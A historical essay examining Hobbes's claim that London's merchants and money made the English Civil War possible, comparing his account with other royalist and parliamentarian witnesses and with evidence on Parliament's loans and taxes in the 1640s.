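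On the war itself, Macpherson is right that property and tax run all through *Behemoth*, and Goldsmith's "neither economic nor social" leaves too much out. But if Hobbes had seen the war as a bid for a constitution that favoured trade, he would surely have put merchants among its leaders. He says the chief leaders were "ambitious ministers and ambitious gentlemen", who envied the bishops and the King's councillors. Townsmen want a new constitution for the sake of wealth only in the sentence about the Dutch. Hobbes attributes the belief in absolute property, which Macpherson thought so important, to the people in general. Macpherson took this to mean people who owned something, but that would still include every freeholder in the country.

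### Disobedience and war

A compromise between the two readings is that doctrine explains why people disobeyed the King and money explains why their disobedience became a war. This matches the opening of *Behemoth*, where the people are already corrupted but Charles could still have raised an army if he had had the money. It also matches Hobbes's account of the Scottish crisis, in which the King's lack of money gave his opponents an opportunity to act on opinions they already held. As Mastnak describes it, Hobbes thought that the English "democraticals", his name for the gentlemen who wanted popular government, encouraged the Scots to resist the new prayer book because they expected that the King would need an army to suppress the Scots and would have to call a Parliament to pay for it.

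Hobbes's account in *Leviathan*, however, implies that Charles was short of money partly because of what his subjects believed. In chapter 29, Hobbes says that a ruler finds it hard to raise money for war because subjects believe their property excludes the sovereign's right to use it. He thought this belief was false because, as he argued in chapter 24, the sovereign creates property by dividing up the land, so a man's title holds against his fellow subjects but never against the sovereign. He compares money to blood, which has to flow into the public treasury and out again to keep the state alive, and on this account the false doctrine had blocked the flow.

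Parliament's wealth also depended on belief, because people who lent on the public faith had to think that Parliament would survive and repay them. Money also influenced doctrine, since preachers pleased tradesmen by saying little against their vices, and Dutch prosperity made Dutch government attractive.

The merchants' hatred of taxes shows how closely money and doctrine combine. Most people who hate a tax still pay it. To refuse it openly and feel justified, a man also has to believe that the King is not entitled to it. Hobbes attributes the hatred to merchants and the belief to almost everyone in England. This makes his position easier to defend than his remark about "mortal enemies" of taxes suggests on its own, because it explains how a dislike as old as taxation could turn into rebellion in one particular generation. It also makes merchants less special, since country gentlemen shared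 the belief that led to rebellion.

The compromise therefore accurately describes what doctrine and money each contributed, but the two causes were not independent. If Hobbes had to rank them, he would put doctrine first, as he did in *Leviathan*, because he thought it caused much of the trouble over money. But he could not have left money out of the explanation, because B's claim that Parliament could never have made the war without the City would make no sense if opinion had been enough.

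### Towns, companies and rich men

In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, after the passage on money, Hobbes criticizes large towns and corporations in a single sentence. He says that a state is sick when it contains a town of "immoderate greatness" that can supply the men and expense of a great army from within its own bounds. He says the same of "the great number of corporations", which he compares to many lesser commonwealths inside a greater one, "like worms in the entrails of a natural man".

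The first half of that sentence is plainly about a place like London, and it anticipates B's "overgrown city with an army or two in its belly". But in *Leviathan* the town is dangerous because of what it can do, and Hobbes says nothing about its merchants or what they want. He added their dislike of taxes and short-sighted pursuit of profit in *Behemoth*.

The second half is harder to interpret, because "corporation" covered so many things. Chartered towns fit it best. A borough had its own magistrates, courts and by-laws, which made it look like a small commonwealth, and Hobbes writes of "corporate towns" when he discusses Parliament's supporters in *Behemoth*. But he cannot have meant to exclude companies altogether, since in chapter 22 he also uses "corporation" for a company of merchants, and he puts universities and colleges in the same category. The worms are best read as corporations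 of every sort. He complains that there were so many of them, each with some authority of its own, and does not single out commerce. In chapter 22 he had compared lawful associations to the muscles of the body, so he did not think corporations were diseases in themselves.

Hobbes's case against the trading companies, also in chapter 22, concerns prices, not rebellion. He grants that few merchants can fill a ship on their own and that they have good reason to share one, but they can do that without a charter. They incorporate to gain more, and the charter gives them what he calls a double monopoly, as sole buyers and sole sellers. A company with the only right to trade with some country is the sole English buyer of goods for that market, so it can pay English producers less. It is also the sole English seller there, so it can charge foreigners more. On the return voyage it buys at low prices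 abroad and sells at high prices at home. The monopoly harms the English through its dealings in England and foreigners through its dealings abroad. Hobbes does not want to abolish the companies, which he thinks would be very profitable to the state if their members acted as one body abroad and competed with one another at home. Taylor notes that Thomas called this opposition to monopoly at home "extremely advanced" but not essential to Hobbes's politics.

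Hobbes also warns about rich individuals. One of the lesser diseases in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, which he compares to pleurisy, is the collection of the state's wealth "in too much abundance" in one or a few private men. He says that this happens through monopolies and farms of the public revenue. The customs farmers fit this description, and they were the King's lenders, whom Parliament ruined in 1641. So the wealthy Londoners whom Hobbes comes closest to identifying in *Leviathan* had made their money from the Crown and had strong reasons to want it to survive.

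Hobbes did think that wealth could give a private man power. In chapter 10 he says that riches are power when their owner is generous, because they win him friends and servants, but that without generosity they only expose him to envy. Adam Smith later objected, in a passage that Taylor quotes, that a man who comes into a great fortune does not necessarily acquire any civil or military power. Hobbes had partly answered this objection already, since he thought money gave a man power only if he used it to gain followers. He also treats the over-popular subject as a separate danger, citing Julius Caesar, who won the affection of his army. A rich man who pays for soldiers has not necessarily won their loyalty, and A accuses the City's merchants of assuming that he has.

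Later readers have often treated these subjects as one, and Hobbes gave them some excuse by writing "citizens, that is, merchants". Macpherson combined the City's money, the merchants' character and the general belief in property into a single market interest. Taylor infers from Hobbes's attack on chartered monopolies that he wanted a smaller role for government in the economy. That may be true of trade within England, but in chapter 24 Hobbes gives the sovereign the right to decide where subjects may trade abroad and in what goods. His reason is that some merchants would otherwise supply the enemy for gain.

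Hobbes comes closest to linking the companies to the rebellion when A complains that merchants make the poor sell their labour at the merchants' own prices. This closely resembles the argument in chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, where the company sets whatever price it likes on the people's work. But in *Behemoth* Hobbes says this of merchants in general and does not mention a charter or a monopoly. To accuse the trading companies of helping to start the war, he would have had to explain why they would attack the Crown that had granted them their privileges, and he never tries to.

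## Hobbes as a witness, and what other contemporaries said

Hobbes saw almost nothing of what he reports about London in the 1640s. He left for Paris late in 1640, around the time the Long Parliament first met. Harrison (2023), in *Thomas Hobbes and the phenomena of civil war*, follows Hobbes's thinking through his letters. In 1647, after the first civil war, Hobbes wrote that he had no "inclinations" to go home and still thought England dangerous for him. He did not return until the winter of 1651 to 1652, some months after *Leviathan* came out in London.

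He therefore missed the crowds at Westminster, the change of leadership in the City, the wartime loans and the army's march into London in 1647. Other people must have told him about these events, and in Paris they were probably royalist exiles, who had lost the war and had strong views about who was to blame. Particular informants are difficult to trace because only 211 letters to or from Hobbes survive, compared with 3,656 for Locke, according to *The Correspondence of Thomas Hobbes* in the London Review of Books.

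### What he knew at first hand

Hobbes knew the London companies before the war. He served the Cavendish family, the earls of Devonshire, for much of his life, and in the 1620s he was secretary to William Cavendish, the future second earl. Noel Malcolm's *Hobbes, Sandys, and the Virginia Company* (1981) shows that on 19 June 1622 Cavendish gave him a share in the Virginia Company, the joint-stock company that had founded the colony. Malcolm found Hobbes recorded at 37 company meetings over the next two years. Hobbes probably attended more, because the clerks named the grander members and covered the rest with phrases such as "with diverse others".

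He also did some of the company work. In March 1623 the sister company that ran Bermuda, of which Cavendish was governor, asked Hobbes and its deputy governor to look into a dispute about tobacco. A shareholder had let his planter sell the crop to anyone he liked, although the company claimed the sole right to resell it.

Cavendish and his ally Sir Edwin Sandys, a leading opponent of royal policy in the House of Commons, were fighting Sir Thomas Smythe for control of both companies. Smythe was a City magnate who had also governed the East India and Levant companies. His circle lent the Crown money and collected its taxes in return for offices and privileges. In May 1623 the Crown put Cavendish and Sandys under house arrest, and a year later it forced the Virginia Company to close.

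Hobbes therefore knew the subject when he described how merchant companies fix prices. But what he saw in the 1620s does not fit his later claim that merchants are natural rebels. The great City merchants financed the Crown, and the people in trouble with it were noblemen and gentlemen, including his employer. His employer's side lost to the City men, which may have left Hobbes with a grudge, though that is a guess. Malcolm thought Hobbes made little use of this experience in his philosophy. Later scholars have found more of it in *Leviathan*, but Hobbes does not draw on it in *Behemoth* when he explains why merchants rebelled.

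Hobbes was living in Paris when another rebellion, the Fronde, began. In 1648 the Parlement of Paris, a law court, not an elected assembly, resisted new royal taxes. When the government arrested two of its judges, Parisians put up barricades until it released them, and in January 1649 the royal court fled the city. A quarrel that began with taxes had turned the capital against its king, so A's rule that great capitals "must needs be of the rebel party" may owe as much to Paris as to London. But Hobbes never says so, and judges, not merchants, led the first stage of the Fronde.

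Hobbes was back in England for the last eight years before the Restoration, during which Cromwell expelled the Rump, the Protectorate collapsed, and the City refused to pay a tax in 1660. That refusal prompts B's bluntest remark about the City. But the remark is about 1642, and living in England in 1660 did not make Hobbes a better witness to the start of the war.

### What Hobbes added to his sources

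Hobbes mostly condensed James Heath's chronicle, so comparing the two shows what he added about the City. Seaward does this for the collapse of London's resistance to the army in 1647. Heath wrote that "the wealthier sort began to flinch" from their promises in order "to save their bags", because people were saying that the army would plunder the City. Hobbes kept the fear of plunder and generalized from it, saying that men who get rich by trade look only at their present profit and would never have sided with Parliament if they had understood how obedience protects wealth.

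Heath's sentence is about frightened people in one week, so it can't support a theory of why merchants had backed Parliament five years earlier. Hobbes also undercuts the theory himself. He describes the rich traders as blind to everything but profit, but a few lines later he says that their leaders, the Lord Mayor and aldermen, seem to him "to haue taken the wisest course", since surrender was sure to save their goods and resistance was not.

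Some of his changes are smaller. Heath describes Parliament's military preparations in the autumn of 1642 separately from the alarm in the City. Hobbes combines the two, so that Parliament seems to call out the trained bands in a panic.

Hobbes's joke about London's "great belly" rests on a more serious mistake. For his account of the months before the war, Hobbes used a collection of official papers published by Edward Husbands. It included a reply that Edward Hyde, later Earl of Clarendon, wrote on the King's behalf, which sarcastically summed up Parliament's principles in a list of outrageous propositions. Seaward shows that Hobbes copied propositions from this list as if Parliament had written them. B admires their "plain dealing" and then makes the joke, which mocks Londoners for accepting doctrines that Hyde had worded as satire.

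In a few places Hobbes seems to have had private information. He describes the Earl of Newcastle's success in the north more favourably than Heath does, and Newcastle was a Cavendish, the family Hobbes served. He also knows details about Manning, Cromwell's spy at the exiled royal court. Hobbes might have heard such things as a nobleman's secretary or as an exile himself. None of the additions that Seaward traces to private information concerns a London merchant.

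### A reputation to defend

Hobbes was about eighty when he wrote *Behemoth*, and he thought he was in danger. The restored bishops and their supporters regarded him as a threat to religion and government, and in October 1666 the Commons passed a resolution that was meant to lead to an attack on *Leviathan*. The historian Philip Milton, whose view Seaward reports, thinks the threat of a heresy prosecution was much greater in Hobbes's imagination than in reality. But Hobbes feared one, and he had come home to live under the republic, so he had good reason to write as a loyal subject.

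Hobbes took his risks elsewhere in the book, when he attacked the Anglican clergy. Seaward thinks the book's central purpose was to show Charles II that these clergy, who boasted of their loyalty, were as untrustworthy as the Presbyterians. The Anglican clergy taught that a subject should refuse a command contrary to God's law and suffer the punishment patiently. Hobbes replied that this still made the subject the judge of what God commanded. He wanted the universities to teach obedience based on his own principles. The Earl of Clarendon, the Church's chief protector in government, had fallen from power in August 1667, and Seaward suggests that Hobbes saw this as an opportunity.

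Merchants were a much safer target. Seaward notes that A's list of those who seduced the people was already familiar from other royalists, so it would not have shocked a courtier. Hobbes had little to gain by inventing a charge against the City, but also little reason to check one his readers already believed.

### The same charge from other royalists

Royalists had been blaming London in print for twenty-five years. The anonymous pamphlet *Londons confession but not repentance* appeared in August 1643 at Oxford, the King's wartime capital. Its full title, listed in Linguistic DNA's *Selected quad for the lemma*, blames the start and prolonging of the rebellion "principally" on "that rebellious city". The writer says that the King's opponents tested their support on Twelfth Night by spreading a rumour that he was coming with 1,500 horsemen, and that 50,000 or 60,000 men were instantly in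 arms. The alarm may well have happened, but the number is not credible, because it would have been about one in seven of greater London's men, women and children, and several times the strength of the trained bands.

*Persecutio Undecima* (1648) is a better source, because its author had lived in wartime London. He was probably Robert Chestlin, a royalist minister, though the British Museum's note on the work puts a question mark after his name. His main subject is the expulsion of the London clergy, and he counts 115 ministers who lost their livings in and around the capital. One is a Mr Chestlin of St Matthew Friday Street, who was assaulted in his own house and then imprisoned in Colchester.

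Early in the tract, the author explains why so many people had wanted a Parliament, giving a selfish reason for each of eight groups. Courtiers wanted to replace the King's favourites, lawyers wanted the business of the church courts, and country people hoped to stop paying tithes. The last group is "All sorts of Trades and Companies in London". He says they expected a Parliament to increase their trade, and that nearly every incorporated body in London had a petition asking for something. He adds that they complained loudly about monopolies, although they were the greatest monopolists in the kingdom.

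This is close to Hobbes's account, with important differences. Unlike Hobbes, the author accuses London's companies, but he means the City's incorporated trades in general and does not single out the overseas merchants. He thinks they wanted favours from Parliament. He mentions the hope of escaping taxes when discussing the gentry and says that freeholders and "all sorts of people" shared it, so he does not treat it as a motive peculiar to merchants. He does say that defiance over money helped two of London's four members of Parliament win their seats. By his account, Alderman Soame had gone to prison over ship money and Samuel Vassall had resisted the customs. He attributes Matthew Cradock's seat to his support for New England and Isaac Pennington's to his religious zeal.

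His most useful observation is that Parliament had "politicly drawn" Londoners into lending it vast sums, after which they had to support it or lose their money. He gives an example from 1647, when a crowd burned down the excise office in Smithfield. Moderate citizens had wanted the King to come to London, but now they feared that if he came nearer, people would stop paying the taxes that secured their loans. So they let the King's enemies petition in the City's name to keep him away. "Money was the bottom of the business," he concludes. This fills a gap in Hobbes's account, which never properly explains why men who hated taxes went on paying for the war. In the author's view, they had become creditors, and a creditor may keep supporting a government he dislikes because it owes him money.

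He does not think most Londoners, or the richest ones, began the rebellion. He puts the puritan party at less than a fifth of the City, "those of the younger and meaner sort". In Langbourn ward, which had more than three hundred householders, the party could not get sixty votes in a Common Council election. He says it won by attending every meeting and by replacing "ancient grave men" on the council with young enthusiasts. If he is right, Hobbes was wrong to treat the City as a body of rich merchants who chose rebellion because of their profession.

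The author had his own quarrel with Londoners about money. He says they legally owed the clergy 2 shillings and 9 pence in tithes for every pound of rent, or nearly £7 on a house let for £50, but disguised their rents with false leases and paid five or ten shillings. A minister who had resented his parishioners' meanness and then lost his income was likely to see greed everywhere, and in this tract he sees it in almost every group except the loyal clergy.

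Clarendon gives religion and propaganda more weight. In his *History of the Rebellion* he writes of "great towns and corporations" where preachers and agents from Parliament "had poisoned the affections" of people who already had a "natural malignity". He doesn't explain this malignity or mention taxes or profit there. As a member of the Long Parliament until 1642, he had seen the crisis in London that Hobbes missed. Hammond (2022), in *Clarendon's moral History*, says Clarendon began the work on 18 March 1646, in exile on the Isles of Scilly. According to *Extracts from Clarendon's History of the Rebellion* (2024), he wrote one text between 1646 and 1648 and another in a second exile between 1668 and 1670, and later combined them. The *History* was not published until 1702 to 1704, so Hobbes can't have taken the point from the published book.

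Hobbes and Clarendon were still not independent witnesses. Clarendon had drafted some of the royal declarations that Hobbes used as a source, and the two had once been acquaintances. Heath seems to have compiled his chronicle largely from wartime newsbooks. By the 1660s royalists had been reading one another's explanations for a generation, so five of them blaming London is much weaker evidence than five independent writers doing so. *Persecutio Undecima* is the most independent of the accounts, since its author reports much that he saw himself. It is also the account that least matches Hobbes's description of the merchants as rich and hostile to taxes.

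### A witness from Parliament's side

Richard Baxter, a puritan minister who served as a chaplain in Parliament's army, had no wish to discredit its supporters. In his autobiography, published in 1696, he says that only a minority of the gentry in most counties sided with Parliament, but that most tradesmen and freeholders did, along with "the middle sort of Men". He thought this was especially true in the towns and counties that lived by making cloth. In the wording Homans quotes, Baxter qualifies the claim about the gentry with "as some thought", but not the claim about tradesmen.

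He also reports how each side explained the pattern, in a passage that *Civil war, 1642–6* quotes. Parliament's supporters said that regular dealings with London had made tradesmen "a far more intelligent sort of men" than peasants who followed whoever seemed strongest. The King's supporters answered that the gentry understood affairs of state better. Parliament's side thought commerce made people well informed, whereas Hobbes thought it made them short-sighted. Most of Baxter's tradesmen were also not the people Hobbes had in mind, since a weaver or shopkeeper in a provincial cloth town had little in common with a London merchant who had grown "excessively rich".

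Baxter reports that Parliament's supporters made a legal argument about taxes. They said that the King disliked Parliaments because they curbed monopolies and corrupt officials. They argued that he could rule without Parliaments permanently only by taxing people on his own authority, and that nobody's property, liberty or life would then be safe. People who believed this could consistently refuse a small tax from the King and pay a large one to Parliament. Hobbes could explain that choice only by saying that someone had fooled them.

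Baxter nevertheless thought that religious differences did most to fill Parliament's armies. Many royalists also blamed the preachers. White's *Preaching, Print, and Politics* (2019) observes that contemporaries thought parliamentarian preachers played a central role in stirring up the rebellion. Hobbes put the Presbyterian ministers first on his list. *Persecutio Undecima* agreed that the preachers were indispensable but claimed that the leaders used religion as a cover. It repeats a story that John Hampden, one of those leaders, had privately admitted that people would not help them without the appeal to religion. The story is hearsay from an enemy, and it implies that the people who did help cared about religion.

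The testimony shows that royalists believed, long before Hobbes wrote, that London had made the rebellion possible. Baxter's agreement also makes it likely that tradesmen and cloth towns leaned towards Parliament. The testimony cannot establish that Hobbes was right about why, because the witnesses variously name taxes, trade, debts, law and religion. It also cannot show that Parliament would have failed without the City. No writer in these passages adds up what London lent and compares it with what Parliament raised elsewhere.

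## What the war's finances show

If Parliament "never could have made the war" without the City, it must at some point have needed money that nobody else could supply. Historians' studies of many of the accounts support B's remark fairly well for the autumn of 1642. The remark fits the later years much less well, because Parliament by then relied mainly on taxes, which Londoners had to pay whatever they thought of the war.

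### The King's credit in 1640

Robert Ashton's *The Crown and the Money Market* (1960) is a standard account of royal borrowing before the war. Sussman's *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* describes Ashton's work on the City as mainly a study of the loans the Crown forced on the corporation. By 1640 the Crown could get little more from such loans. The aldermen had refused Charles £100,000 for the Scottish war, and that summer he tried two other ways of raising money from merchants. Both damaged his credit further.

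In July 1640 Charles I stopped merchants from withdrawing about £130,000 in gold and silver that they had left at the Tower of London to be coined at the royal mint. They protested, and he released it in return for a loan of £40,000, but London's merchants now knew that their money was not safe at the Tower.

In August the king bought the East India Company's stock of pepper on credit, taking 607,522 pounds at 2s. 1d. a pound. He was to pay the total, about £63,300, in instalments. His agents resold the pepper at once for 1s. 8d. a pound and raised about £50,600. In effect he had borrowed £50,600 and promised to repay 25 per cent more. The Company was still owed most of the money when the war began.

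In Hobbes's dialogue on the common law, a philosopher asks how a king can protect anyone without "ready money, upon all occasions" to pay soldiers. Charles had no ready money in 1640, and few lenders believed his promises. The livery companies lent him £50,000 only after he had agreed to call a Parliament and a group of peers had offered their own security. This suggests the lenders cared at least as much about who was borrowing as about the taxes Hobbes says they hated.

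### Two armies in the north

Under the truce that ended the second Scottish war, the English had to pay the Scottish army £850 a day until the two sides agreed a treaty. Charles also had his own unpaid army in Yorkshire, and the Long Parliament had to find money for both armies. It voted six subsidies and a poll tax, but the money came in slowly, so it borrowed from the City, and some members of the Commons offered personal bonds as security.

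Parliament did most of its later borrowing this way. It voted a tax, borrowed against it, spent the loan at once and repaid the lenders from the tax. This gave the lenders some political power, because Parliament needed the next loan before it had repaid the last. In the spring of 1641 some citizens held back money until Parliament had dealt with Strafford.

These loans are poor evidence that the City wanted a rebellion. Charles had agreed to the taxes that backed them, and part of the money paid his own soldiers. A Londoner who lent to Parliament in 1641 might well have thought he was helping to end a war.

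Early in 1642 Parliament voted another £400,000. It set a fixed total for each county to raise, rather than a rate for each person to pay, and used the same method for its main wartime tax.

### Investing in Ireland

The offer of Irish land that Hobbes describes became law on 19 March 1642 as the Adventurers' Act. An "adventurer" was an investor who risked, or "adventured", his money in return for land that was to be taken from the defeated rebels. At the prices Hobbes quotes, the 2.5 million acres on offer would have raised about £1 million. Investors eventually paid a little over £300,000.

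The Adventurers' Act of 1642 offered the closest thing to a share in a war, since investors would get nothing unless their side won. But Charles had assented to the act, and it was meant to pay for a war in Ireland.

Londoners also lent for Ireland through their livery companies. On 2 June 1642 Common Hall put forward a loan of £100,000, which Downs traces through the companies' minute books. Each company's quota was based on the store of grain it kept, and Parliament promised 8 per cent interest on the public faith. The quotas were £10,000 for the Merchant Taylors, £9,000 for the Grocers and £200 for the Blacksmiths. The twelve greatest companies eventually paid £76,800 between them.

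Many companies did not have the cash and borrowed it from their own members, some of whom demanded high returns. The Drapers promised forty-seven lenders £9,730 in return for £6,902. One of them, Alderman Thomas Adams, lent £1,080 and was to get back £1,500. These men look like the merchants Hobbes described, who put their own profit first, although their profit came from their own company. The Merchant Taylors, by contrast, raised only £600 in five weeks, until Alderman Abraham Reynardson pledged £2,400.

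Several companies also worried about where the money would go. The Clothworkers answered that they did not think they were bound to lend. The Ironmongers objected that Common Hall had no right to commit them, and promised their last £2,400 "for the service of Ireland only".

They had reason to be suspicious. On 28 July Parliament's Committee for the Defence of the Kingdom asked the committee for the Irish investors to lend it £100,000 for use in England. A note at the foot of the letter records that the investors' committee agreed on 31 July. Downs takes this to be the money the livery companies had raised. But the letter went to the committee that handled the investors' money, and a matching round sum is weak evidence that the funds were the same.

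In either case, people had given £100,000 for a war against Irish rebels, and Parliament used it to prepare for a war against the King. The money helped Parliament a great deal, but it is almost no evidence of whether the people who provided it wanted to fight the King.

### Plate, horses and pressure

Parliament had meanwhile asked openly for money to defend itself. In its Propositions of 10 June 1642, it invited people to bring cash, silver plate, horses and weapons to the Guildhall, the City's headquarters, where four aldermen served as treasurers. People within eighty miles had a fortnight to respond, and those further away had three weeks. Parliament promised lenders the same 8 per cent interest and added 2s. 6d. a day for the upkeep of each horseman.

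About 150 members of Parliament were the first to pledge, offering nearly 200 horses and more than £8,000. Royalist writers later described Londoners bringing in so much plate that the treasurers had nowhere to put it, and women giving up their thimbles and bodkins. The surviving accounts list 3,757 horses, which Parliament's officials valued at £54,724.

Many of the most generous givers were not great merchants. Ann Sacheverill, a widow in Aldersgate Street, gave horses and equipment worth £244 in less than two weeks that autumn. John Pym, who led the opposition to Charles in the Commons, had pledged two horses and £100.

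Officially people could refuse to contribute, but the City pressured them. At least twenty-one of the collectors in the central wards were captains in the trained bands. A list printed on 2 November 1642 named fifty-six people, eleven of them ministers, whom soldiers had arrested for not contributing. Parliament did not make payment compulsory until more than three weeks later, so some of that year's "voluntary" contributions must have come from people who were afraid to refuse.

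The loans met Parliament's needs. On 13 September Essex wrote from Northampton to ask for £100,000. Coates found, in a book that Downs cites, that the City collected the money in four days. Coates had earlier studied the effects of Parliament's taxes, loans and contracts on the capital in *The impact of the English Civil War on the economy of London* (1997).

*Military Finance and the Earl of Essex's Infantry in 1642* (2010) uses 263 pay warrants and a treasurer's account book to compare what the army's treasurers paid the foot soldiers with a model of what the soldiers should have received. The infantry got full pay from August until the end of October. Essex therefore had enough money to pay them at the time of the first big battle, at Edgehill on 23 October, although earlier historians had suspected that a shortage helped to explain why he failed to win it.

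By late November Parliament wanted more than people would readily give. According to British History Online's *War loans* (2011), the Lord Mayor wrote a letter on 26 November asking citizens to lend £30,000, and ministers read it out in London's churches two days later. Twenty-three people in the parish of St Pancras Soper Lane lent £568. An equal share for each of the hundred or so City parishes would have been about £300.

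On the same day, 26 November, Parliament ordered assessors to charge anyone who had given nothing, or too little, up to a twentieth of his estate. Downs found that this "twentieth part" brought in £72,007 from London. The wards paid, on average, only 47 per cent of what the assessors demanded. Bread Street Ward, near St Paul's, paid 72 per cent, and Portsoken, on the eastern edge, paid 26 per cent.

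Downs cautiously treats a high rate of payment as a sign of support for the war. This is doubtful, because the assessors were supposed to charge people who had not contributed properly. In a strongly parliamentarian ward, the keenest supporters might already have given and owed nothing, leaving mostly reluctant people on the list. That could help to explain why Coleman Street Ward, which contained the most famous puritan parish in London, paid only 44 per cent. Downs's explanation, that opinion in the ward was mixed, is also plausible. A man might also pay because he feared prison or had a persistent collector, rather than because he believed in the cause.

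### How long a loan would last

*Military Finance and the Earl of Essex's Infantry in 1642* uses an estimate of £30,000 a week for the cost of Essex's army. A month is about four and a third weeks, so the army cost roughly £130,000 a month. The £100,000 that Essex asked for in September would have paid for:

£100,000 ÷ £30,000 a week = 3.3 weeks, or about three-quarters of a month.

The same sum can be done for the other money that London gave or helped to raise.

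| Money | Sum | How Parliament got it | Weeks of Essex's army |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Livery companies' loan, June 1642 | £100,000 | Quotas for each company | 3.3 |
| Irish investors' money, July 1642 | £100,000 | Diverted from Ireland | 3.3 |
| Essex's request, September 1642 | £100,000 | Public appeal | 3.3 |
| Lord Mayor's request, November 1642 | £30,000 | Appeal through the churches | 1.0 |
| Twentieth part, from November 1642 | £72,007 | Compulsory levy | 2.4 |

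The total is £402,007, or thirteen weeks' money. If Downs is right that the first two rows are the same £100,000, the total falls to £302,007, or ten weeks. Both totals are rough because the livery companies and the Lord Mayor may not have raised everything they were asked for, some investors in Ireland lived outside London, and the table leaves out the horses and most of the plate.

The figure of £30,000 a week may also be too high for an established army, since Essex's officers were raising and equipping theirs from nothing. In February 1645 Parliament set a tax of £53,436 a month to pay the New Model Army, which was about as large as Essex's. At that rate £100,000 would have lasted almost two months, and the full total in the table would have lasted seven and a half months.

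Parliament first imposed a regular tax to pay for the war in February 1643, six months after Charles raised his standard. London's money therefore covered between about two-fifths and all of those six months. This is the best financial evidence for B's claim. But the war went on until 1646, and even on the lower cost estimate, London's money would have paid for one army for less than a fifth of the war.

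### From loans to taxes

Parliament's main direct tax was the assessment, which began as the weekly tax of almost £33,000 that Hobbes mentions. Parliament fixed a total for each county or city, and local assessors divided it among the inhabitants according to their property, so Parliament did not have to value every estate in England. Because the total was fixed, if one man paid less, his neighbours had to make up the difference. The City of London's quota was £10,000 a week.

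The City also taxed its own inhabitants. In April 1643 the Common Council ordered a levy of fifteenths, an old form of property tax, and authorised the Lord Mayor to have collectors seize the goods of anyone who refused to pay. A month earlier, according to a royalist newsbook, an officer of the trained bands had broken up a crowd of nearly a thousand apprentices protesting against the twentieth part.

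The excise was harder to introduce. Pym proposed a tax on "superfluous commodities" in March 1643, and the Commons voted it down. Sir Edward Nicholas, the King's secretary, wrote hopefully in April that Parliament's supporters in London could not hold out for long without one. In May the Commons agreed to charge a shilling a barrel on beer, ale, cider and perry, and soon added duties on raisins, figs and currants. The full excise followed on 22 July, after Parliament had suffered a run of defeats. It included a 5 per cent charge on imported goods such as groceries, silk and paper.

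*Parliament in Crisis* argues that historians have neglected how close Parliament came to failure that summer. When the Commons debated peace proposals, people said that the City would arrest the leading peacemakers and take over the war if the proposals passed. Whether or not anyone intended this, the rumour suggests that people believed the City could do it.

Hobbes could hardly object to the excise as a kind of tax. *Examining the influences on English excise taxes after 1643* points out that he recommended taxing consumption in 1651. He thought that everyone should help pay for government because everyone enjoys the peace and security it provides, and that a person's consumption is the best measure of how much they benefit.

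Parliament had two other large sources of money. It held London and most of the other big ports, so it collected most of the customs duties, which went mainly to the navy. It also took over the estates of leading royalists and collected their rents, a process called sequestration. Downs, again using Coates's figures, puts the proceeds of sequestration in London at £33,268, more than in any county except Suffolk.

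### Why lenders kept lending

Parliament went on borrowing even with taxes in place, because soldiers needed their pay before collectors had brought the money in. It borrowed against the next assessment or the next year's excise. Unlike loans on the public faith, these loans gave lenders a claim on a particular source of money.

*The Excises under the Long Parliament, 1647–1648* (Coffman 2013) explains that Parliament chose the first excise commissioners partly because they were willing to lend to it before the tax came in. The customs farmers had lent to Charles in much the same way. When the commissioners could no longer lend enough, Parliament let private lenders advance money on the excise as well. Coffman traces the origins of England's public debt to these experiments.

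*Persecutio Undecima* notes that men who had lent to Parliament had to go on supporting it or lose their money. Suppose a merchant has lent £100 for a year at 8 per cent and thinks Parliament has an even chance of winning. He will get back £108 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so the loan is worth £54 to him. Parliament then asks for £20 more on the same terms, and he believes the new money will raise its chance to 80 per cent. If he lends it, he will be owed £129.60, which at those odds is worth about £104, or £84 after subtracting the new £20. He is therefore better off lending again, even if he dislikes Parliament and wishes he had never lent to it.

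The weak point in this argument is that one man's £20 would not change the outcome of a war, so he would do best if everyone else lent and he kept his money. The argument holds only if lenders act together, as they could through the Common Council and the livery companies, or can be made to pay. This may be why Parliament so often gave quotas to companies and parishes instead of waiting for individuals to volunteer.

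Parliament's creditors did not necessarily need it to win outright, since a peace in which the King agreed to honour its debts would have repaid them just as well. Lending therefore gave Londoners a reason to keep Parliament from being crushed, but not always a reason to keep fighting.

Some of the companies certainly had cause to regret their loans. Downs found that by the spring of 1643 several were selling their silver to pay their debts. The Innholders had borrowed money to lend to Parliament, and in May they sold £100 worth of plate because their creditors would not wait for Parliament to win.

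### London's share

In 1642 Parliament paid for its army mainly with gifts and loans, and London was the largest single source. From 1643 it had a regular tax, and by 1645 it was paying the New Model Army chiefly out of the monthly assessment. The excise paid for much of the rest, and lenders mostly supplied money that taxpayers would later repay. This change from loans to taxes is hard to measure because many loans from 1643 onward were advances on taxes, so adding the two together would count the same money twice.

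London's share of the taxes was much larger than its share of the population. The whole built-up area had perhaps 7 per cent of England's people, but the City's £10,000 was about 30 per cent of the weekly assessment of 1643. Downs, citing figures from Coates, reports that London paid about £488,000 of the £853,000 raised by the excise between 1647 and 1650, or 57 per cent.

The first percentage reflects what Parliament demanded, which was more than it could get. A full year at £10,000 a week would have come to £520,000, over seven times what the twentieth part had just brought in. The second shows where officials collected the excise, not who bore the cost. An importer in London might pay the duty on a bale of silk and then add it to the price he charged a shopkeeper in Norwich, whose customers would end up paying part of London's 57 per cent.

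The central accounts also overstate London's importance, because they omit much of what the counties did for themselves. Crawshaw (2013), in *Military finance and the Earl of Essex's regular army*, describes a war in which many local communities armed and fought on their own account, while Westminster authorised taxes and directed money and supplies. Crawshaw sets Essex's army within the growth of what Michael Braddick and others call the "fiscal-military state", a state that expands its power to tax and borrow to pay for armed forces. On this view, the lasting change was in government, and London's loans helped Parliament survive until it could tax the whole country.

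James Scott Wheeler makes a similar argument from the records of the customs, excise and assessment. According to a review of his book *The Making of a World Power* in Reviews in History, average spending on land forces rose from under £100,000 a year in most of the early seventeenth century to over £700,000 in the 1640s and 1650s. Loans from a few hundred rich Londoners could not have supported spending at that level for two decades.

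The account of Francis Coling of Warwickshire, published by Warwickshire County Council, shows what the change meant outside London. Coling wrote that he and his mother had lent £21 3s. 4d. in money and plate. From May 1643 he also had to pay 2s. 4d. a week, later reduced to 2s. and then 1s., towards the wages of a parliamentary colonel's soldiers. By August 1646 he had paid just over £18 in weekly tax, which was less than the loan but had continued for more than three years.

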